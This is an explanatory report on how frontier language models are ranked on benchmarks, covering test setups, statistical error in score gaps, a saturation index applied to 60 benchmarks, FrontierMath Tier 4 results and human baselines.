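# Ranking frontier language models when benchmarks are saturated or contaminated

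## What benchmarks measure and how rankings are made

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. This report covers large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which take in text and produce text. They can also write and run software when connected to the right tools. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. Companies consult leaderboards when choosing a model.

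Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, are hard to rank by benchmark scores. They all score near the maximum on many well-known benchmarks, so the gaps between them may be due to chance. Some scores are also too high because the model's training data included the test questions or many similar ones. Knowing how scores are produced helps readers judge how much of a lead is real.

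### From one answer to a place in the table

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 items, each a graduate-level science question with four possible answers. The tester sends the model a question, the four options and an instruction to end its reply with the letter of the option it chooses. A short program then searches the reply for that letter and awards a point if it matches the answer key.

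SWE-bench Verified tests coding with 500 items drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. In one, Django, a toolkit for building websites, wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break. The model gets the bug report and the unrepaired code, and has to fix the bug. The tester then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against breaking something else. The model earns the point only if every test passes, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

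A benchmark score is usually the percentage of items solved. Because models give different answers on different runs, testers often run the whole set several times and average the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes this practice for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. One question on GPQA Diamond is worth about half a percentage point, and one item on SWE-bench Verified is worth a fifth of a point. Models are ranked by their percentages, but the ranks don't show the gaps between scores. Models at 91%, 90.5% and 70% rank first, second and third, as would models at 91%, 75% and 70%.

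Combining several benchmarks also requires choosing a method, such as averaging the percentages, averaging the ranks, or fitting a statistical model to all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind a single index that covers 264 models. The choice of method matters because averaging ranks, for example, can let weaker models change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weaker models that finish behind both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on the third test and its average rank worsens to 2.0, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, reports in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that adding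 weak models can also reorder the top contenders on popular multi-task benchmarks, and that rankings become more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse.

### What the tester decides

A score measures a model's performance in a particular test setup, which consists of the prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring code. The table compares typical setups for the two kinds of item. Its coding setup comes from Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

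| Part of the setup | Multiple-choice item | Coding item |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question, four options, required answer format | Bug report, description of the tools and budget, instruction not to alter the tests |
| Tools | Usually none | Command line, file editor, tool for applying code changes |
| Computing budget | Reasoning effort, maximum length of reply | Up to 2 million newly processed tokens (word fragments) and 20 million reused ones; memory and time |
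| Environment | None needed | Isolated Linux system with no internet and no record of later repairs |
| Scoring code | Search for the chosen letter | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |

These decisions now matter little for the multiple-choice item. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that each words its instructions differently. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, also range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much, though six points would move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

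In coding benchmarks, the model works through a scaffold (also called a harness or agent), the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface used to connect to the model can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

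The clearest evidence on how computing resources affect scores comes from *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic ran one model with one scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and varied only the memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly stopped tasks from crashing, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before. For example, one task calls for fitting a statistical model, and some language models start by installing a large set of standard software packages, which crashes if there is too little memory. Models that write the mathematics from scratch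 don't need the extra memory.

Tight resource limits therefore favour models that work efficiently, while generous limits favour models that make good use of extra resources. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but they are different. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leads below 3 points on such coding benchmarks deserve scepticism until testers have documented and matched the setups.

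### Most capable, best as shipped, or best for a given user

"Which model is best?" can mean any of three questions, and a ranking that answers one can be misleading about the others.

To find out which model is most capable, a tester should give every model the same prompt, tools and budget, so that differences in score come from the models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, running every model in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that offers only a command line. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since hardly anyone buys a model in that form.

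A company choosing between finished products wants to know which does best as shipped, in the developer's own scaffold. Switching from a common scaffold to the developers' own can reverse the ranking. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that in Terminus 2, a common scaffold, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 73.9% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 66.1%. In their developers' own tools, Gemini solved 65.8% in Gemini CLI and Claude solved 68.9% in Claude Code. Each figure has a margin of error between 2.5 and 2.8 points, so only Gemini's lead of almost eight points in Terminus 2 looks clearly larger than chance.

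The best model for a given user depends on what that user needs, and a benchmark's scoring rule may leave out most of those needs. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid four people who maintain software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, but it shows that code can pass the tests without being useful to a maintainer. Users also care about price, speed and tone. A ranking also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular use, which *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) distinguishes from whether it is better than an alternative. The top model may be unfit for a hospital's purpose, while the tenth may be adequate for a small shop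 and much cheaper.

### Saturation, contamination, test preparation and votes

An invented test of 100 chemistry questions can illustrate the terms that come up most often in disputes about rankings.

A benchmark is **saturated** when the top models score so near its ceiling that testers can no longer reliably tell them apart. The ceiling is the highest score the benchmark allows in practice, which is about 97% if three of the chemistry questions have wrong answers in the key. Two models at 96% and 97% may still differ greatly in chemistry, but the difference would show only on questions harder than any in the test. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a set of questions is sensitive to differences in ability close to the questions' own difficulty. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* counts GPQA among the saturated tests. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench apply the idea to single tasks,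 removing a task as saturated when the latest models all solve it five times out of five.

**Contamination** is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. Suppose a student posts the chemistry questions and answers on a forum, and a developer trains a model on a copy of that forum. The model may then score 90% instead of 80% despite having learned hardly any more chemistry. Its score can rise even if it can't recite the answers, just as students who have seen an exam beforehand do better without knowing it by heart.

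**Training on the test task** means training on material that resembles the test's tasks but doesn't include the test items. For example, a developer might write 50,000 new chemistry questions in the test's four-option format and train a model on them. The model's score would rise partly because it had learned more chemistry and partly because it had practiced that kind of exam, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

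**Preference voting** scores models by people's choices instead of an answer key. A user asks a chemistry question, reads two anonymous answers and picks the better one. A formula then turns many such votes into one score per model. If 60 of 100 users prefer model A because it explains every step, A ranks first, even though the other 40 wanted only the result and would be happier with B.

### From speech recognition to language models

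People used benchmarks to choose between computers before they used them to choose between learning methods, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). For the first three decades of AI, researchers mostly judged work as other scientists do, through peer review and theoretical agreement. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the change to the 1980s, when AI projects had fallen short of their early promise and the US government, which funded AI research, wanted measurable progress.

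The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes how Charles Wayne, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, arranged for the national standards institute to create shared collections of speech and judged the research groups he funded by their results on them. The best-known collection, TIMIT, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and was already split into one part for training systems and another for testing them. Researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987.

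Image recognition followed the same pattern on a larger scale. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, had an informal leaderboard on a researcher's personal website. It has long been saturated, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%. ImageNet was much harder. Its yearly competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, asked systems to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and counted an error when the right label was not among a system's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network won and set off the present era of deep learning, and then to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%.

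Language models can attempt almost any task someone can put into words, so testers began combining many subjects into one benchmark. The best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Hardt notes that technology executives now cite their company's MMLU score in presentations to shareholders.

### Why public tests worked anyway

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Statistics textbooks therefore tell researchers to keep test data hidden and use them only once, at the end. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet, ran tens of thousands of evaluations on the popular ones and kept whatever raised the score. One would expect this to produce models that fit the quirks of one test set and are no better at anything else.

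The best evidence on how tuning models to a test affects their ranking comes from an experiment that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran a large collection of published models on the new tests. Every model did worse, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, even for recent models, whose builders had had the most time to tune them to the old test. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

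Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably produce rankings rather than scores. The finding that one model is more accurate than another held for many sets of pictures, while a score such as 95% accuracy holds for only one.

It is less clear why competition did so little damage. One explanation is that researchers publish only when they beat the previous record by a clear margin. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into a procedure in which a leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old record again. Someone who resubmits with small random changes then learns almost nothing about the test set from most attempts, and so has little to exploit. Blum and Hardt proved that such a leaderboard measures its best model accurately. But the proof covers an idealised version of what researchers do, and Hardt thinks the field was mostly lucky.

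Some rankings, however, did not carry over. In the 1990s another method, the support vector machine, matched neural networks at reading digits. This was partly why researchers lost interest in neural networks, which later proved far superior on ImageNet. Koch and Peterson add that once the field judged progress by accuracy on shared tests, researchers had little reason to explore approaches that did not promise quick gains, a harm that no replication can detect.

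A more important limitation for ranking language models is that the ImageNet experiments compared systems trained on the same data. Language models train on web text that differs between developers and that outsiders usually cannot inspect. A weaker model may score higher because its training data included more of the test questions or material like them. The stability of the ImageNet rankings therefore doesn't guarantee that the rankings on a current leaderboard are stable.

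### Who publishes rankings, and what they stand to gain

Developers publish a table of scores with nearly every new model. They choose the test setup, and they want their model to rank first. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that the only two comparable SWE-bench Verified results in the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 belong to two older Anthropic models. None of this amounts to fabricating scores. When Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA scores for top models against its own measurements, it found no significant differences, although a test of 198 questions could easily miss a gap of a few points. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

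Developers also influence which benchmarks count. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended that others use SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks stay in use, but it also bases safety decisions on these results, which gives it a reason to want them accurate.

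Independent testers such as Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety have no model to sell. Their reputations depend on both accuracy and speed, which conflict. Epoch AI found that companies hosting other developers' models serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, and testers most want results when a model is new. Testers can also have financial ties to developers. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies help pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs. This funding is a good reason for the maintainers to publish the data behind their results, which they do, but it is not evidence of bias.

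Voting sites, of which Arena is the largest, need a steady stream of visitors and a steady supply of new models from the companies they rank. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481 on Arena. With scores this close, a developer that learns what the site's voters like could move from fourth place to first without building a more capable model.

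## Checking whether a benchmark still separates the leading models

Every benchmark score depends partly on luck. The items are a small selection of those the benchmark's makers could have written, and a different selection would have favored different models. A model's answers also vary from run to run. Statistical tests estimate how much this luck is likely to change a score, and a reader can do the simplest ones with a calculator.

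### The chance error in a score and in a gap

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score. If a model solves a share p of n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 95% on 1,000 items therefore has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a score of 93% has one of about 0.8. By convention, researchers report a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which contains the true value in about 95% of such tests.

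The gap between two scores has a larger error than either score, because luck can raise one and lower the other. If the two errors are independent, the error in the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares. Here that is about 1.06 points, so the 2-point lead is about 1.9 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so the lead is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

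The errors are not independent, however, if both models answered the same 1,000 items. A selection with many hard items lowers both scores and leaves the gap much as it was. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic, therefore recommends a paired test, which compares the models item by item. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
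|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 910 | 40 |
| **First model wrong** | 20 | 30 |

The 940 items on which the models agree don't help decide which is better. On the other 60, two equally good models would each win about half, and the difference between their wins would have a standard error of about √60, or 7.7 items. The actual difference is 20 items, about 2.6 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time.

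The paired test is more sensitive here because the models tend to miss the same items. If their mistakes had coincided only by chance, they would have shared three or four misses instead of 30, and the paired test would have given 1.9 again. Miller expects even unrelated models to agree somewhat on which questions are hard, and calls the gain in precision "free".

A leaderboard that publishes only totals doesn't provide enough information for this test, which depends on how many questions both models missed. If one model misses 50 questions and another misses 70, they could have anywhere from 0 to 50 misses in common, so the first model's lead could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5 standard errors.

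The square-root formula is also unreliable near the top of the scale. It gives a model that solves every item a standard error of zero, even on a test of ten questions. On small or nearly solved benchmarks, it is safer to count the items that only one of two models solves. If the first model solves everything the second solves, it needs at least six extra items to pass the 5% test, because two equally good models would split six such items six to nil about 3% of the time, but would split five items five to nil about 6% of the time. If the second model solves even one item that the first misses, the first needs eight extra items.

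Six items are worth 0.6 percentage points on a 1,000-item benchmark, 3 points on the 198-item GPQA Diamond and almost 15 points on a 41-item benchmark. Once the second-best model misses fewer than six items, a single run cannot establish that another model is better, however large the true difference is.

Larger tests help, but the number of items needed grows quickly as the difference between models shrinks. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 independent items to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time. For two models that disagree on 6% of items, as in the table above, the same formula gives about 1,170 items for a 2-point difference and 4,700 for a 1-point difference.

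### Related items, repeated runs and different setups

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into many languages. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 2,500 items but only 250 different problems. When Miller grouped the related items, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled, so a lead that looked like three standard errors could be only one.

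The error in a single run comes from luck in the choice of items and luck in the model's answers, and the square-root formula covers both. Averaging over several runs reduces only the luck in the answers. In an example of Miller's where item difficulty is evenly spread, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. On a benchmark of 198 items, running each model ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Models near the ceiling vary less than this example assumes, so smaller differences between them can be detected, but extra runs still reduce only part of the error.

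Testers who run a benchmark several times can misreport the error in two ways. They may treat ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions, which makes the estimated error far too small. Or they may report only the spread between runs, which shows how much the score varies on the same questions but not how much it would vary with a different set of questions.

Published error margins are often too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing programs report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one, which would cut the paired lead in the example from 2.6 standard errors to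 between 1.0 and 1.6.

Differences in test setup are harder to deal with because adding items or runs won't average them out. ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn to solve unfamiliar interactive environments, is an extreme case. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9% in another setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the higher figure, with a footnote explaining that OpenAI changed two settings to better match real-world use.

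Small differences in setup matter when scores are close. If mismatched setups typically moved the gap in the worked example by 1 point, its total error would rise from 0.8 to about 1.3 points, and the paired lead would fall to 1.6 standard errors. OpenAI's table also gives each model's best score at any effort level. The best of several results partly reflects luck, so these scores are slightly too high, and more so for models tested at more levels.

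### An index of saturation, applied to 60 benchmarks

One simple measure of whether a benchmark still separates the leading models is the spread of scores among models from the same period, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses. But this measure doesn't account for the number of questions. A 2-point spread would be well outside chance on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, but could easily be chance on the much smaller GPQA Diamond.

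*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares the spread of the top models' scores with its likely error. It distinguishes saturation, which requires scores near the ceiling, from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling. When scores stagnate, the models may be stuck for the moment, or the test may be too noisy to separate them.

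The difference matters because stagnation can end. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark where new kinds of model ended the stagnation. That version has since become saturated, with five models scoring between 97.5% and 98.5% in OpenAI's announcement.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index from the five best scores on a leaderboard. They divide the gap between first and fifth place by its standard error to get R, and define the index as exp(−R²). Five identical scores give an index of 1. The index is 0.70 when R is 0.6, 0.37 when R is 1, and 0.02 when R is 1.96, the usual threshold for a significant difference. They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high saturation.

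To choose the benchmarks, they first went through 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring rules, usable leaderboards and mentions in at least five reports. They then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, and a second person reviewed every entry.

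Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. The researchers selected well-known tests instead of sampling at random, so this percentage is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The study is more useful for comparing saturated tests with the others. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers. English-only tests were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age.

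### How much the count of 29 depends on one choice

Akhtar and colleagues modify the usual standard error in the index by replacing the number of items, n, with its square root, so a test of 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest ones from getting tiny errors and very low saturation scores.

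But larger tests measure more precisely, and replacing the number of items with its square root removes much of that advantage. Suppose the models at 95% and 93% in the worked example were first and fifth on a leaderboard. With the square root, the index is about 0.89, close to very high saturation. With all 1,000 items, it is about 0.03, which counts as low.

Some correction is reasonable, because related items and differing setups make the ordinary error too small. But replacing n with its square root multiplies the error by 4.7 for a test of 500 items, by 5.6 for 1,000 items and by about 18 for 100,000. Messing's finding implies a factor of at most 2.5, and the largest clustering effect Miller measured was a factor of three. The table shows the index recalculated for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples, with their default, with 2.5 times the ordinary error, and with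 the ordinary error.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index, default | Index, 2.5 × ordinary error | Index, ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
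| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

LiveBench and MATH-500 still look highly saturated with the middle correction, but LiveCodeBench does not. LiveCodeBench is one of the 29 even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart.

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they used the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of their five bins. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3% in place. They argue that the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changes. The orders with the square root and with the full n have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean they were identical. They add that most benchmarks that move go to a neighbouring bin, though three of the five in the table move by two or three bins.

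The stable order supports comparisons between benchmarks well, such as old ones against new ones, but it doesn't support the count of 29, which depends on where the values fall relative to 0.7.

The evidence on age is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant on its own. In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. But the effect of test size is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because it divides by an error that shrinks as a test grows. Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their test items private, far too few to show whether doing so delays saturation.

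The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, whatever that score is. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as stagnated. At least one of the 29 benchmarks therefore fails half of their own definition. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart without good estimates of noise and of the true ceiling.

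Out-of-date leaderboards add to the uncertainty. The five MATH-500 scores in the study come from models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MATH-500 or MMLU score. Developers may drop a test because it is saturated or expensive, or because their model does badly on it. Whatever the reason, the index for that test still reflects only an earlier generation of models.

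Later work has done more to extend the index than to test it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) added writing benchmarks and found that all but one were highly saturated, mostly with top scores well below the maximum, whereas the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had top scores near 100%. Majumdar suggests that writing tasks have a lower ceiling because readers disagree about what is good, so no model can satisfy all of them. This is plausible, but noisy scoring or a temporary limit of current models would produce the same clustering, and we can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

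### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 98%

A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking models in little more than a year. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems written by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A researcher in the right field may need several days to solve one of the harder problems.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
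| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | | 1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 of 41 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 of 41 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 87.8% each | 36 of 41 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | 2 |

Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven. In addition, the version 2 scores come from OpenAI's announcement, whereas Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro itself. Still, the rise within each version is far too large to be due to chance.

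A small gap between models may not reflect a real difference in ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, in different setups, that each solved six problems, only four of which were the same. Because results vary this much, Epoch AI rightly did not treat a one-problem lead as significant.

The same caution applies to some gaps that look large. On FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this 30-point difference is not statistically significant. The square-root formula would put it at about 2.2 standard errors, enough to count as significant. An exact calculation, which is more reliable with so few problems, gives about a 7% probability of a difference at least that unlikely if the two groups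 were equally hard for the model.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. But the fifth model in OpenAI's table is 24 points behind the first, so the saturation index for the table's five models is about 0.18, which counts as low.

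Both verdicts are partly right, because Tier 4 can still rule out weaker models but can no longer rank the very best. It separates GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5, which solved ten fewer problems. But Astra leads the Claude Fable models by only four problems, and a lead of at least six is needed to establish a difference. Tier 4 also can't measure any improvement on Astra, since a perfect model would solve only one more problem.

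The index fails in the opposite direction on a benchmark that models have barely begun to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. The default index is about 0.78, which indicates high saturation, even though the models solved almost none of the problems. The index is therefore safe to use only alongside the scores.

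### When to call a tie

A reader can check a leaderboard lead in six steps with a calculator. The example uses GPQA Diamond scores from OpenAI's announcement: GPT-6 Astra 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 93.7% each, and Claude Fable 5 92.6%.

1. **Convert the gap into items.** If each score comes from one run and the gap is smaller than six items, call it a tie. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is between one and two questions.
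2. **Divide the gap by its standard error.** Use the paired test if item-by-item results are available and the independent formula if they aren't. Even the gap between first and sixth place on GPQA Diamond is only about 1.5 standard errors by the independent formula. A paired test might still find a difference there, so the verdict is "not shown" until someone runs it.
3. **Check how the publisher calculated the error.** It should group related items and include the luck in the choice of items as well as the spread between runs. If there is no explanation, doubling the published error is a sensible precaution.
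4. **Compare the setups.** On coding benchmarks, apply Anthropic's 3-point rule unless the setups match.
5. **Raise the bar when comparing many models.** Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs will differ "significantly" by chance. To claim that one model beats each of nine others, a lead of about 2.8 standard errors over each is a better threshold than 1.96.
6. **Give tied models the same place.** Sometimes this can't be done neatly. On Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra is tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5, while the data leave open whether Fable 5.1 is ahead of Opus 5. It is better to list such pairs than to force them into an order.

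A tie means the test has not found a difference, though one may exist. By the independent formula, GPT-6 Astra's true score on questions like GPQA Diamond's could be anywhere from 3 points below Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 5 points above it. A user who needs to know that two models are equally good should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that every difference in the range is smaller than that.

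Models tied on one benchmark may be far apart on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the five best coding models as of March 2026 were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. September scores show that the gap on GPQA Diamond has since narrowed. When a benchmark can no longer separate the candidates, extra decimal places will not help, and the useful next step is to find a harder or larger benchmark that tests the same skill.

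### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that models clustering near a benchmark's ceiling may simply have mastered the task, if the benchmark is valid and tests a clearly defined ability. For that conclusion to hold, the scores must be near the highest that correct answer keys allow, which rules out stagnated tests such as LiveBench. The models must have earned those scores without seeing the answers, and they should do equally well on new items of the same kind. The items must also cover the whole task, including its rare and awkward cases.

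These conditions are easier to meet for narrower tasks. A test of adding three-digit numbers can cover its subject almost completely, and a model that always passes fresh versions of it can add three-digit numbers. FrontierMath Tier 4 covers a small part of mathematics and includes only problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems but only two of the 68 open conjectures. Its Tier 4 score therefore shows mastery of problems like those in Tier 4, which is remarkable but much narrower than mastery of research mathematics.

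Mastery also depends on how many failures the user can accept. A model that solves all 500 items of a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A student who wants help with homework can ignore that, but a company that sends the model 10,000 such tasks a day might face up to 60 failures a day, and would need a much larger test to check whether the rate is really that high.

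## Measuring models that score higher than people

Finding a harder test becomes difficult once models outscore the people who would normally write the questions, check the answers and provide a comparison score.

### What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Changing the group or the conditions can change the score a great deal. Here are some invented results for a test of 100 chemistry questions:

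| Who took the test | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who finished secondary school | No references, one minute per question | 30% |
| Chemistry graduates | No references, one minute per question | 65% |
| Chemistry graduates | Web search, 30 minutes per question | 85% |
| Specialists, each answering questions in their own field | Web search, 30 minutes per question | 95% |

A model that scores 80% would beat graduates working from memory and lose to the same graduates given a search engine and more time. Pay also affects human scores, because people who earn a flat fee per question gain most by answering quickly, while a bonus for each right answer gives them a reason to check their work.

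Researchers compare models with different groups of people depending on their purpose. For comparison with people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. METR wants a comparison with people who do technical work for a living, so, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average.

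Readers often can't find out how testers collected a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. A language model located the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry against the source. Only 49 of the benchmarks had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. Just one report stated a time limit, and just one gave the screen resolution. Without a stated time limit, a reader can't tell whether people who scored 85% had a minute or an hour. Some teams may have set a limit without reporting it, and text-only benchmarks may have better records.

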